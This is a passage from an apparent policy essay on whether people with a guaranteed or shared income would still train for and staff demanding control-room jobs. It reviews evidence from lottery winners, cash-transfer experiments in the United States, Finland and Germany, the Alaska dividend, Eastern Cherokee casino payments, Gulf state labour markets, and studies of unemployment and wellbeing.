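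Even those millionaires lived in a society where nearly everyone else went to work. The 91,000 American winners compare with around 154 million working-age taxpayers. A winner who stayed at home would have found most friends busy during the day. If everybody received the money at once, employers would have to offer higher pay, which might bring some people back to work, but social pressure to have a job might also weaken. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

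These studies also offer little evidence about recruits. Brülhart and colleagues left out everyone under 30 because young people's earnings depend so much on their education. The American and Swedish results cover changes in earnings, hours and jobs, but not whether a 22-year-old with money in the bank would still sign up for years of training.

### Experienced, well-paid staff

Grid dispatchers, reactor operators and air traffic controllers mostly earn more than the average worker, and the best of them have decades of experience. Their pay and their age suggest opposite answers about whether they would stop working after a windfall.

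Operators' high pay makes them less likely to quit after a modest windfall, but they might still work noticeably less. In the highest quarter of American incomes, each extra dollar of unearned income a year reduced yearly earnings by 67 cents. The operator from the earlier example, who earns $72,000 and receives $20,000 a year from a trust, would therefore earn about $13,400 less. If all operators made the same cut entirely by working fewer hours, each desk would need six people instead of 4.9. Some of the reduction would actually come from people leaving.

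Extra pay may also become less effective at filling unpleasant shifts. An extra $10,000 of unearned income per year did not make American winners change employers more often, but it raised their chance of moving to a lower-paying employer by about 2 percentage points and reduced their chance of moving to a higher-paying one by about as much. Golosov and colleagues interpret this as winners accepting lower pay in return for better conditions. Among high earners, the change was mostly a drop in moves to higher-paying employers. Control rooms need people at night and at weekends and usually pay extra for those shifts, but richer staff might turn them down. The Swedish winners, however, were no more likely than before to change employer, occupation or industry.

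Early retirement is probably the greater danger. In the Swiss and American records, people in their late fifties and early sixties were especially likely to stop working when they could afford to, and in a control room they are often the ones who remember the last serious failure. American water utilities already face a wave of retirements. If an income for everyone brought that wave forward, the utilities would lose their most experienced staff first, and those staff would have less time to train successors.

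## Guaranteed income experiments: effects on work and training

Younger people will have to replace the operators who retire. Guaranteed income experiments give more direct evidence on whether they would train for a difficult job if they had money of their own. In these experiments, researchers choose people at random to receive a regular payment that does not require them to work. The researchers can also ask participants about courses, job searches and free time, which tax records don't show.

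### $1,000 a month for three years

The most detailed of these experiments took place in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people and $50 a month to another 2,000, who served as the control group. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their average household income was $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

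The research organisation OpenResearch led the project. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI funded $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, and the project grew out of Sam Altman's belief that some form of basic income may be necessary as AI replaces workers.

The payments were tax-free gifts and did not shrink when a recipient earned more. They therefore produced an income effect with almost no substitution effect, as a lottery prize does.

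*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared recipients with the control group using surveys, employers' wage reports to state agencies, and a phone app in which participants logged everything they did over 24 hours. In the September 2025 revision, the share of people in work was 3.9 percentage points lower among recipients than in the control group. Recipients also worked one to two hours less per week, and their income apart from the payments, most of it earnings, was about $1,800 a year lower. This income rose in both groups, but by less among recipients.

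It is easy to check the $1,800. Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year, and their other income was lower by about 16 cents for each of those dollars:

$11,400 × 0.16 = $1,824

For the whole household the reduction was 29 cents per dollar:

$11,400 × 0.29 = $3,306

The household figure is nearly twice as large because partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Vivalt and colleagues revised their paper again in January 2026, changing the estimates slightly, to 4.1 points and 28 cents.

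The household's marginal propensity to earn was about −0.28, assuming that recipients saved none of the money. That is a weaker response than the −0.52 for American lottery winners in general, but very close to the roughly −0.29 for winners in the lowest quarter of incomes. The −0.29 figure assumes that the average conversion from prize to yearly income holds for them too.

The estimated effect depends a lot on the data source. In surveys alone, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job, but in employers' reports alone the gap was 6.6 points. Employers' reports leave out gig work and some contract work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs. A cheaper trial that relied only on surveys would probably have found a much smaller effect.

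Most of the reduction came from people having no job, not from people working slightly shorter weeks. Vivalt and colleagues think this may be because low-paid jobs rarely let people choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of employed participants wanted to work more or less than they did. Control rooms also run on fixed shifts. If inflexible hours led people to stop working, offering part-time posts might keep some operators who would otherwise leave.

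### Did recipients build new skills?

On average, recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure. The time diaries were precise enough to rule out even a small increase in time spent on self-improvement.

Formal education did not change much either. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on the degrees people obtained, using enrolment and degree records that cover 97% of American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Recipients spent $44 a month more than the control group on human capital, which is less than 5 cents of each extra dollar. That category also includes healthcare, childcare and other spending on children, so the extra spending on courses was even smaller.

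People can also learn by moving to a better job, and extra cash might let them wait for one. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) describes recipients as more deliberate in their job searches. They were more likely than the control group to apply for work but sent about 0.8 fewer applications every three months, though the difference in applications sent could be due to chance. Their jobs were no better. Vivalt and colleagues combined 35 measures of job quality, including benefits and training, and could rule out even a small improvement. Recipients earned an average of 13 cents an hour less than the control group, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents.

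Recipients who were in their twenties at the start completed slightly more post-secondary education than their counterparts in the control group, but the difference is not statistically significant. Recipients in their thirties completed slightly less, if anything. The younger recipients also reduced their work more than older recipients did, which would make sense if some of them had gone back to college. The September 2025 abstract included the statement that younger participants "may pursue more formal education". By January 2026 it had only the more cautious statement that the estimates generally appear larger for younger people.

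Before the results came out, Vivalt and colleagues asked economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict them. The economists were fairly accurate about work but expected larger gains in education and hourly pay than the study found.

Three years of payments would have been long enough for some demanding courses, including a reactor operator's usual training, but most recipients seem to have had other priorities. Their circumstances may partly explain the result. The average participant was 30, more than half lived with children, and the first year fell in the pandemic. A part-time student may also need more than three years to finish a degree, and a few dozen people could have retrained successfully without noticeably changing an average over 1,000.

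### The American experiments of 1968 to 1980

The US government ran four earlier experiments with a *negative income tax*, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws part of it as the family earns more. *The negative income tax* (1981) gives the typical terms in one of them: a guarantee near the poverty line, which was $6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977, and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned. On those terms, a family earning $4,000 would receive

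$6,191 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $4,191

for a total income of $8,191. If a parent earned another $1,000, the family would keep only $500 of it. The income effect and the substitution effect therefore both discourage work.

As expected, people worked less. Men worked 7% less on average and women 17% less, according to figures from the economist Gary Burtless reported in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*. The largest reductions came in Seattle and Denver, where the payments were most generous.

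These figures are less reliable than the recent ones. Families received larger payments if they hid some of their earnings, and this underreporting made the drop in work look bigger than it was. Vivalt and colleagues also list errors in the random assignment and different dropout rates between the groups. The first experiment began in New Jersey in 1968 with 1,216 people in the treatment group, which shrank over the next four years, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024).

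The experiments provide weaker evidence on training than on work. The analysis always focused mainly on hours of work, as the economist Eric Hanushek noted in a paper on participants' other responses, and researchers mostly treated education as secondary.

### Finland, 2017 to 2018

Finland's government mainly wanted to get unemployed people into work. It randomly chose 2,000 people who were receiving minimum unemployment benefits and instead paid them a basic income of €560 a month for two years. Nobody could opt out. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) compared the recipients with the 173,222 similar people who stayed on the ordinary benefits.

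The basic income was roughly equal to the benefit after tax, so it made people no richer while they were out of work. But they no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the €560 if they found one. The average recipient would have gained about €1,150 from a job paying €2,000 a month, after taxes and lost benefits, compared with €690 under the ordinary rules.

Even so, recipients worked only 1.5 days more in 2017 than the control group, who averaged 49 days, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2018 the gap was 6.6 days, but a benefit reform that January affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the basic income caused.

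Recipients could also skip the state's programmes for jobseekers, which include training courses, work practice and subsidised jobs, but most still took part. They spent about 97 days in these programmes in 2017, only 11% less than the control group. Verho and colleagues think the main reason was money, since people who attended could receive a supplement of €4.74 a day plus €9 for expenses. Some parents also had to follow the ordinary rules to keep a supplement for their children.

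About €14 a day seems to have kept most people coming to training, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fill courses when attendance is optional. But these people were living on €560 a month, and someone with a generous permanent income would presumably want more. The figures also measure attendance, not how much anyone learned.

### Germany, 2021 to 2024

The German pilot resembled the OpenResearch trial but was much smaller. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years, with no work requirement and no reduction for earnings. The researchers selected participants from more than two million applicants. All the participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and most had a job. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with a control group of 1,580.

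Recipients were as likely to be employed as the control group. About 3% switched from full-time to part-time work, and the average working week was 1.3 hours shorter, but neither change was statistically significant.

Bernhard and colleagues also asked people for the lowest wage they would accept in a new job. Recipients named an average of €2,424 a month after tax, and the control group €2,497. The difference could again be due to chance, but there is no sign that the money made people demand higher pay. Recipients sent fewer job applications, which suggests that they were more content to stay in their current jobs. If so, a guaranteed income could help employers keep experienced operators but make it harder to recruit them from elsewhere.

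The share of people in training or education fell in both groups as people finished their courses, but it fell by 2.6 percentage points less among recipients. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that the money may have allowed some people to stay in education longer. With 107 recipients, however, 2.6 points is about three people, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 8.

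### Why the results differ

The four programmes changed people's incentives in different ways, and this explains much of the pattern.

| Programme | Richer when out of work? | Share of extra pay that people kept | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1968–80 | Yes | Lower | 7% less among men, 17% less among women |
| Finland, first year | No | Higher | 1.5 more days a year, possibly chance |
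| Germany | Yes | Same | 1.3 fewer hours a week, possibly chance |
| OpenResearch | Yes | Same | One to two fewer hours a week |

Work fell most where both incentives discouraged it. Finland was the only country where the programme increased the reward for working, and work didn't fall there. Verho and colleagues suggest that it rose so little because many recipients lacked the skills for a job that paid enough to make a difference. A third of recipients had only basic education, and long-term unemployment was common.

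The German and OpenResearch results are compatible, even though employment did not change in the German trial and fell by about 4 percentage points in the OpenResearch trial. The German trial was so small that Bernhard and colleagues could only rule out changes of more than about 5 points in either direction. Weekly hours, measured by survey, fell by about 1.3 in both countries. The American reduction is statistically significant mainly because that trial had nearly ten times as many recipients.

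The same problem affects many other pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, counts 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised and published results on employment, and on average the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the thirty had 500 or more recipients, and a small trial can easily miss a drop of 4 percentage points. Many of these pilots also paid less than OpenResearch did, or for a shorter time; one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year.

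The participants differed too. The Germans lived alone, so they had no partner who could also work less. They had applied for the money, and most had steady jobs. In the 1970s, many American wives were second earners, and their families could probably manage without that wage more easily than families could today.

### Temporary payments and permanent income

None of these payments could permanently replace a wage. OpenResearch's $12,000 a year was about a third of what the average person in the control group lived on. The German payment came closest, at about 60% of participants' usual take-home pay. Responses to these payments, or to a typical lottery prize, cannot simply be scaled up to the $150,000 a year that Barnett and colleagues imagine.

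The time limit also gives people a reason to keep working. An operator who quits when the payments start has to find another job when they end, with rusty skills and a three-year gap to explain. Staying would be sensible even for someone who would leave at once if the income were permanent. *Evaluation of the experiment*, by Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues, points out that the Finnish participants knew from the start that their payments would last two years.

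In economic theory, a three-year experiment could greatly understate how people would respond to a permanent income. Someone who plans for a whole lifetime would treat three years of payments as a modest lump sum and spread it over the coming decades. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that such a person would save about 90% of the money and spend only about $95 more a month, so the response to a permanent $1,000 a month would be roughly ten times as large. But the recipients appear to have used nearly all the money as it arrived, either by buying more or by working less, so the understatement is probably much smaller in practice.

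Temporary payments can also produce some larger responses than permanent ones would. Under a negative income tax that takes half of a person's earnings for three years, time off means losing less income than usual during those years. Someone who was planning a long break, a baby or a college course might move it into that period and work more afterwards. A permanent programme would give them no reason to move it. This argument applies less to the German and OpenResearch payments, which did not change what an hour of work paid. Some people may still have taken a break or a course early because they could afford it only while the payments lasted.

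People seem to have planned around the end date. In Germany, the shift to part-time work happened mostly in the middle of the three years and had largely faded by the last six months. American recipients did more to look for a job in the final year, and the gap in employment narrowed after the payments stopped. It is hard to tell whether these people would have gone back to work anyway or did so only because the money was running out.

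The difference between temporary and permanent income matters even more for training. Extra income makes a course easier to afford, but it also makes the higher wage afterward less necessary. A three-year payment mostly has the first effect, because recipients still have decades of working life ahead and almost as much reason as before to learn something that pays. If few of them trained even then, a permanent income probably wouldn't produce many new grid operators by itself. Those who did train would have to want the work for some reason other than the wage, or the employer would have to pay them to learn it, as Finland did on a small scale.

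Like the lottery studies, the experiments can't show how employers would react if everyone had the money. Jauhiainen and colleagues note that the Finnish recipients were few and lived all over the country. Measuring employers' reactions would require paying everyone in the same place.

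## Alaska, the Eastern Cherokee and the Gulf states: income shared by a whole population

When everyone in a place is paid a shared income, each person has less need for a wage. People also spend much of the money locally, so shops, builders and clinics need more staff and may raise wages. Over the years, people may change their minds about which jobs are worth having. Alaska, the Eastern Cherokee in North Carolina and the Arab states of the Gulf have all shared income this way for decades.

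### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil royalties in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident, including children, an equal share of the returns. The dividend has usually exceeded $1,000 per person a year since 1996, and an average household gets about $3,900. The dividend doesn't shrink when people earn more, and unlike the payments in the guaranteed income experiments, it has no end date.

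Nearly all Alaskans receive the dividend, so the state contains no control group. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) built one from other states using synthetic control, a method that weights those states so that their average resembles Alaska before the dividend began. For employment, the best match was a mixture of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If Alaska diverges from this synthetic version after 1982, the dividend is a plausible cause. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times, pretending that the dividend had started in other states or other years.

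The study found no clear effect on employment. Between 1982 and 2014, the share of Alaskans in work averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, and about 94% of the pretend dividends produced a bigger gap. But the margin of error ranges from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3, so the study can't rule out a modest reduction.

The share of Alaskans with a part-time job rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, and married women seem to account for much of the rise. Some of them had probably cut back from full-time work, while others may have taken a part-time job instead of none. This result is somewhat fragile. When Jones and Marinescu used the same mixture of states for both employment and part-time work, the rise in part-time work was no longer statistically significant, and employment was 3.2 points higher in Alaska than in the synthetic Alaska built from those states.

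Jones and Marinescu think that local spending offset the income effect. They start from the Swedish lottery study, in which a $140,000 prize lowered employment by about 2 percentage points. A lifetime of dividends is worth about $119,000 to a household, so the income effect alone should lower employment by

2 × $119,000 / $140,000 = 1.7 points

For every 100 Alaskans, the dividend adds up to about $149,500 a year. Jones and Marinescu assume that people spend half of it, that 69% of this spending stays in the state, and that each $100,000 of local spending creates 1.9 jobs:

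$149,500 × 0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 / $100,000 ≈ 1.0 job

One job per 100 people is one percentage point, which leaves a net fall of 0.7 points, within the margin of error. The assumptions come from other studies, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible. The pattern across industries also fits the explanation, because employment fell by 4.8 points in industries that sell mostly outside the state but hardly changed in those that serve local customers. However, the synthetic Alaska was a poor match for the real one in these industries even before 1982.

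This is less reassuring for control rooms than for the economy as a whole. If residents spend their dividends in restaurants and on new kitchens, the extra jobs will be for cooks and carpenters, and might even tempt a few grid dispatchers away. Total employment could therefore stay level while a particular utility struggled to recruit. Rising wages would suggest such competition, but Jones and Marinescu could not reliably measure the effect on wages because no combination of other states had matched Alaska's hourly earnings.

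They also found no sign that workers over 55 reacted more strongly than younger ones, unlike in Switzerland. However, the match was again poorer for these groups. Few people can retire early on a dividend of this size anyway.

### Casino payments to Eastern Cherokee families

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino on its reservation in the mid-1990s. Since 1996 it has given part of the profits to every adult member, whether or not they work. The payments averaged about $6,000 a year, so a couple could receive $12,000. Before the casino opened, a typical American Indian household in the area had an income of $15,000 to $20,000.

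Researchers were already following 1,420 local children, 350 of them American Indian, for a mental health study. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) used the children's ages to estimate the effect of the money. Children who were 9 when the study began in 1993 lived at home for about six years after the payments started, while those who were 13 lived at home for only two. Non-Indian families received no payments, so changes in their children's outcomes showed what would probably have happened without the money.

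Parents did not reduce their work, and some may have worked more. But the casino also brought jobs to the area, which could have masked a small reduction.

The additional years of payments gave the youngest children from families that had been poor about one more year of education by age 21. Akee and colleagues found no clear gain among children from better-off families. Across all families, the youngest children were almost 15 percentage points more likely to finish high school by 19.

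These results are much more encouraging than those of the OpenResearch trial, where adults who received $1,000 a month earned no more degrees than the control group. But the Cherokee children were still at school, and the tribe gave them a reason to finish. Members who completed high school could receive their own payments from age 18, while everyone else had to wait until 21. Akee and colleagues therefore compare the effect on graduation to that of a conditional payment. A government that wanted more people to train could copy the rule, though a reactor operator's licence requires much more training than a high school diploma.

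Everyone in the tribe received the money, but the tribe was a small part of the regional labour market, so local employers could always hire someone who didn't receive it. Alaskan employers couldn't do this within the state, but the payments there were too small to live on.

### How oil money reached Gulf citizens

The closest large example of a population that didn't need market jobs is the citizens of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) states: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their governments shared much of the oil and gas revenue by giving citizens jobs. *Emerging Strains in GCC Labor Markets* (Fasano and Goyal, 2004) described an implicit guarantee of a government post. These posts offered relatively high pay, job security, social allowances and generous pensions. Hours were short enough that many civil servants ran a business on the side, and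 promotion depended mainly on seniority.

Chan and colleagues report that all Gulf governments except Bahrain's and Saudi Arabia's employed more than 60% of the national labour force in 2001. The United Arab Emirates' government employed 90%.

Private firms hired foreign workers instead. Their number in the six countries grew from 1.1 million in 1970 to 5.2 million in 2000, and they held more than 85% of private jobs outside the oil industry. A firm sponsored each worker for a limited period and could dismiss them easily. Foreign workers were also cheaper and, on average, better trained. Private and government pay diverged. In the United Arab Emirates, average private wages fell by almost 8% between 1997 and 2001, while government wages rose by 11%.

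### Why young citizens waited for a government post

The guarantee raised citizens' reservation wage for private jobs. An example with invented numbers shows how far.

Suppose a government post pays $3,000 a month and a private firm offers $2,000. A graduate expects to wait a year for the post, and would lose their place in the queue by joining the firm. If they wait, they will earn government pay for 348 months of a 30-year career, or $1,044,000 in all. Spread over the full 360 months, that comes to

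$1,044,000 / 360 = $2,900

Ignoring interest, the firm would have to offer $2,900 a month to compete, even though the graduate currently earns nothing. It would have to offer more if its hours were longer. If it can hire a qualified foreigner for $2,000, it has little reason to offer the graduate that much.

Chan and colleagues write that the region's high youth unemployment was often voluntary, because young citizens would rather wait for a public or semi-public job they might not get than take a private-sector job available immediately.

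The guarantee also gave citizens less reason to learn something difficult. Education was free at every level, and students expected a government job whatever they studied. Only 18% of university graduates in the Gulf took technical subjects, while 38% took social or Islamic studies and 34% took education. In Qatar, half the citizens working for the government in 1997 had no more than a secondary education. Private employers hesitated to train citizens who might leave at any time.

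The guarantee was probably not the only cause, since illiteracy was still high in the region and secondary enrolment was low for countries with such incomes. Even so, the Gulf experience supports the earlier worry that a permanent income would do little for training.

### Who ran power, water and construction

Foreigners did most of the building and much of the technical work. Fasano and Goyal mention that many foreigners lost their jobs when Qatar reformed its ministries and power sector in the late 1990s, so they had evidently filled many of the positions there.

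More recent figures for Saudi Arabia are less one-sided. The official register data in GLMM's *Saudi Arabia*, a set of tables from a research programme on Gulf labour markets, together with GLMM's matching table for foreigners, give these numbers for the third quarter of 2025:

| Industry | Saudis | Foreigners | Saudi share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas supply | 33,325 | 9,243 | 78% |
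| Professional and technical services, including engineering firms | 137,664 | 153,866 | 47% |
| Water, sewerage and waste | 22,395 | 74,058 | 23% |
| Construction | 419,541 | 2,992,847 | 12% |

Saudis hold most of the jobs in their country's electricity industry, which is the industry closest to the grid control work discussed earlier. The state owns a majority of the main power company, so jobs there probably offer some of the security of government work. Citizens who turned down construction jobs were evidently willing to work for a power company.

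The table counts people by industry, not occupation, so it doesn't show who was on duty in the control rooms. A Saudi in the electricity industry might be a dispatcher or an accountant. The water figure includes refuse collection, so foreigners may well make up a smaller share of the people who run the treatment plants than the figure suggests.

### Bringing citizens into private jobs

By the 1990s, the Gulf governments could no longer afford a government job for every new graduate. They required private firms to fill a set share of their jobs with citizens, but officials found these quotas hard to enforce firm by firm, and employers could still recruit freely from abroad.

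Firms could also meet a quota without changing much. IMF staff wrote in 2025 that companies in Oman had complied with the quotas but expanded by hiring low-wage workers from South Asia, and that foreigners had become the overwhelming majority of private-sector employees.

Saudi Arabia has made the most visible progress. When its Vision 2030 reform plan began, unemployment among Saudis was 11.6% and 22% of Saudi women were in the labour force, according to the trade site People Matters. By the second quarter of 2026, unemployment had fallen to 6.5% and women's participation had risen to 33.7%, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *وظائف قياسية للسعوديين وبطالة 6.5% قرب الأدنى رغم توترات المنطقة* (2026). A record 2.65 million Saudis had private-sector jobs. The government had aimed for 7% unemployment by 2030. Its new target is 5%, according to Narayanan's *Saudi Arabia unemployment falls to 3% as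 labor market expands* (2026).

Saudis have not replaced foreigners, however. GLMM's totals show that between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of employed Saudis grew by about 91,000, while the number of employed foreigners grew by about 781,000, more than eight times as much.

Qatar has shifted much less toward private employment. Only 17% of Qatari workers had private or semi-private jobs in 2023, and the government's target for 2030 is 20%, according to the Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East. In Saudi Arabia, roughly three in five employed citizens now work in the private sector. One likely reason is that Qatar's government could more easily afford to keep citizens on the payroll, since the country's output per resident in 2002 was more than three times Saudi Arabia's. Two countries are not much evidence, but the richer one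 has had less success moving its citizens into market jobs, and countries where work became optional would presumably be richer than either.

It is hard to tell which Saudi measures worked, because the government introduced several at once and there is no synthetic control to compare the country with. Arab News' *Saudi unemployment eases to 3.2% in Q2 on continued labor market strength* credits the quotas and the arrival of women in the workforce. The second explanation is easier to confirm. Women hold about 40% of Saudis' private-sector jobs. During 2025, unemployment fell from 11.9% to 10.3% among Saudi women but rose from 4.3% to 5.6% among men, according to Jadwa Investment's *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026). Much of the success may therefore come from women who previously had few jobs open to them, rather than from men giving up hope of a government post.

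Other measures try to close the gap in pay. The IMF's *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC* (2012) proposed topping up citizens' salaries in private jobs, taxing foreign labour and rewarding citizens who learned the skills that firms needed. A government can also let public jobs become scarcer. Between 1997 and 2001, when government posts were already harder to get, average wages for Saudis fell by 12%. Fasano and Goyal took this as a sign that some citizens had begun to accept lower starting pay. But foreigners' wages fell by almost 17%, so citizens became more expensive to employ relative to foreigners.

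In a survey for the third quarter of 2025 by the Saudi statistics authority, GASTAT, 95.3% of unemployed Saudis said they would accept a private-sector job. Most said they would work eight hours a day or more (87% of men and 71% of women), but only 43% of the men would commute for an hour. People who would accept a job in principle might still refuse it at the wage on offer. The survey question also covers only people who count as unemployed, and about half of Saudis aged 15 and over are outside the labour force, though many of them are students, parents or retired.

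### Are foreign workers a good stand-in for AI?

Citizens of the Gulf states lived largely on the proceeds of oil while foreigners did most of the market work. This resembles a future with optional work, in which people would live on the proceeds of AI while it did most of the work, but the cases differ in two ways that matter for oversight.

Gulf citizens could also hire supervisors from abroad. A firm could recruit a foreign engineer to check its foreign electricians, so a shortage of skilled citizens rarely stopped anything from running. A single rich country could do the same with AI, and Waymo already employs half of its remote agents in the Philippines. This works only while people elsewhere still need the wage. If work became optional everywhere, no country could draw on cheaper foreign overseers, and the lack of trained citizens that the Gulf states could live with for decades would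 become a serious problem. Even while foreign overseers are available, a country that relies on them risks losing many at once, for example in a war.

The other difference is that Gulf governments paid citizens to turn up to work. Unlike an Alaskan dividend, a salary for an undemanding job stops when someone quits. Citizens were therefore choosing between a comfortable job and a less comfortable one, and unsurprisingly preferred the first. Their choices show that people with a good alternative avoid hard or insecure work. They are little evidence of whether people would still take a demanding job if they could have the same income at home. Some might, for the structure and company that a job provides.

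For staffing, though, paying people to be present might be a useful model. A government that wants citizens in its control rooms can offer secure, well-paid posts there instead of giving everyone the same money unconditionally. Saudi Arabia's electricity industry suggests that many people would accept. But overseers also have to be competent, and the Gulf's public posts rewarded years of service more than performance and did not require a technical education. An employer who copied the pay and security would still have to require training and regular skill tests, and some of the people attracted by an easy job would then leave.

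## Marienthal, a refugee camp and a 2026 survey: what work gives besides pay

Some people might work in a control room even if they could stay home on the same income, because a job gives them something besides money. Most of what psychologists know about this comes from studying people who lost their jobs.

### A town that lost its factory

Marienthal, a small settlement south-east of Vienna, depended on a single textile factory. When it closed at the start of the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal*, a 1933 study by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, found that residents borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging. When the researchers asked people to write down how they spent the day, many of the men could hardly account for their time.

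Lazarsfeld and a colleague later reviewed more than 100 studies of unemployment in the 1930s. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) summarises the general conclusion that unemployed people lost purpose, confidence and any structure to their time, and became apathetic rather than politically radical.

Jahoda developed these observations into a theory. People take a job for the pay, which she called its manifest benefit, but the job also brings five unintended, or *latent*, benefits: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and collective purpose. A grid dispatcher's job, for example, organises the week and provides colleagues, a recognised position, something to do and a share in keeping the power on. Jahoda thought losing these benefits was the main reason unemployment makes people miserable. If she was right, many people with a generous income would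 still want a job, or something very like one.

### Was it the job or the money?

The people of Marienthal had also lost their pay. The psychologist David Fryer argued that losing it caused most of the harm, because people who are short of money cannot plan ahead and lose control over their lives. On this view, a secure income would remove most of the misery of unemployment and much of people's reason to return to work.

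Chan and colleagues describe a study by Creed and Macintyre that tested both theories on unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing, as Fryer would expect. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity did not. Creed and Macintyre questioned people only once, so some may have felt that their days lacked structure because they were already depressed.

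The result for social contact is less surprising given European surveys in which unemployed people often see their friends as much as employed people do, and sometimes more. Unemployed people mainly give up clubs and outings that cost money. So employers may not be able to rely on loneliness to attract applicants, at least if everyone can afford to go out.

But when a plant closes, workers' life satisfaction and mental health fall by more than the lost income would suggest, and the harm grows the longer they are out of work. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, losing a job in a plant closure raised a worker's risk of dying by 79% in the first year, and the risk was still 11% higher 20 years later.

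Unemployed people's day-to-day mood is about as good as that of employed people, since most leisure is more pleasant than most work, but they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. Their satisfaction seems to depend partly on what other people expect of them. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age and become retired instead of unemployed, even if their income and routine stay the same.

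This makes Jahoda's theory harder to apply to the future. If part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what other adults do, that part should shrink once many adults stop working. A job would then bring less status than it does today, so one of the five reasons to want one would be weaker when employers most needed it.

### A guaranteed job in the same town

Ninety years after the factory closed, the public employment service of Lower Austria tried the reverse experiment. From October 2020 to March 2024, it guaranteed a job to everyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Some took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, renovation and childcare. Participants could also propose their own projects, such as a bike trail and the refurbishment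 of the local museum.

Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could measure its effects. They paired the first 62 participants by age, sex, education, health, benefits and past unemployment. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started about eight weeks of training in October, followed by a job. The other started four months later. The researchers surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first was supposed to be working and the second was still waiting.

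The first group's average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the second. Their wellbeing was also higher, at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with 0.58. A questionnaire about Jahoda's latent benefits, which also covered financial strain, gave these scores, with higher numbers always better:

| | Waiting | Programme started | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | No |
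| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | No |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | Borderline |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | Possibly |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | Possibly |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | Possibly |

Every score improved, but only 43 people answered these questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The jobs did not noticeably improve mental health or people's sense of their place in society. Kasy and Lehner had expected no change in physical health or in traits such as patience and trust, and they found little or none. This makes it less likely that participants were giving the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

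A year later, participants were still much better off than similar unemployed people in nearby towns, although only about a third of the people approached in those towns replied. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population.

Nobody who was offered a job after the training turned it down, even though refusing carried no penalty. But the jobs paid more than unemployment benefit, so people may have accepted partly for the money. The higher pay also makes it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the work itself. Fryer could point out that the largest improvement in the table was in financial strain.

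### The same money with and without work

To separate the effects of work from those of pay, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money for doing nothing. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh for *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). Refugees there cannot legally take formal jobs, and restrictions on movement keep most of them from informal work in nearby towns, so many have little to do.

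Hussam and colleagues randomly split 745 men and women, aged 18 to 45, into three groups. One group did paid surveying work, another received about the same weekly amount in cash without working, and a control group got neither. If only pay mattered, the first two groups should have ended up feeling about equally well.

Work improved psychosocial wellbeing substantially more than cash did. In a 2021 version of the paper, the researchers reported that cash alone brought no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. The benefits of work were concentrated among men. In the work group, 66% said they were willing to continue for a time without pay.

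This is the best evidence that work itself can make people feel better, and it counts against the simple version of Fryer's argument. It counts less against the part of the argument about control, because a few weeks of cash did not let the refugees leave the camp or plan a different life.

Two-thirds is a surprisingly large share for people so poor, but we shouldn't assume that rich people whose work is optional would do the same. The refugees had almost nothing else to do, while a grid operator with a good income could travel, study or coach a football team. Working unpaid for a short time is also a much smaller commitment than years of night shifts.

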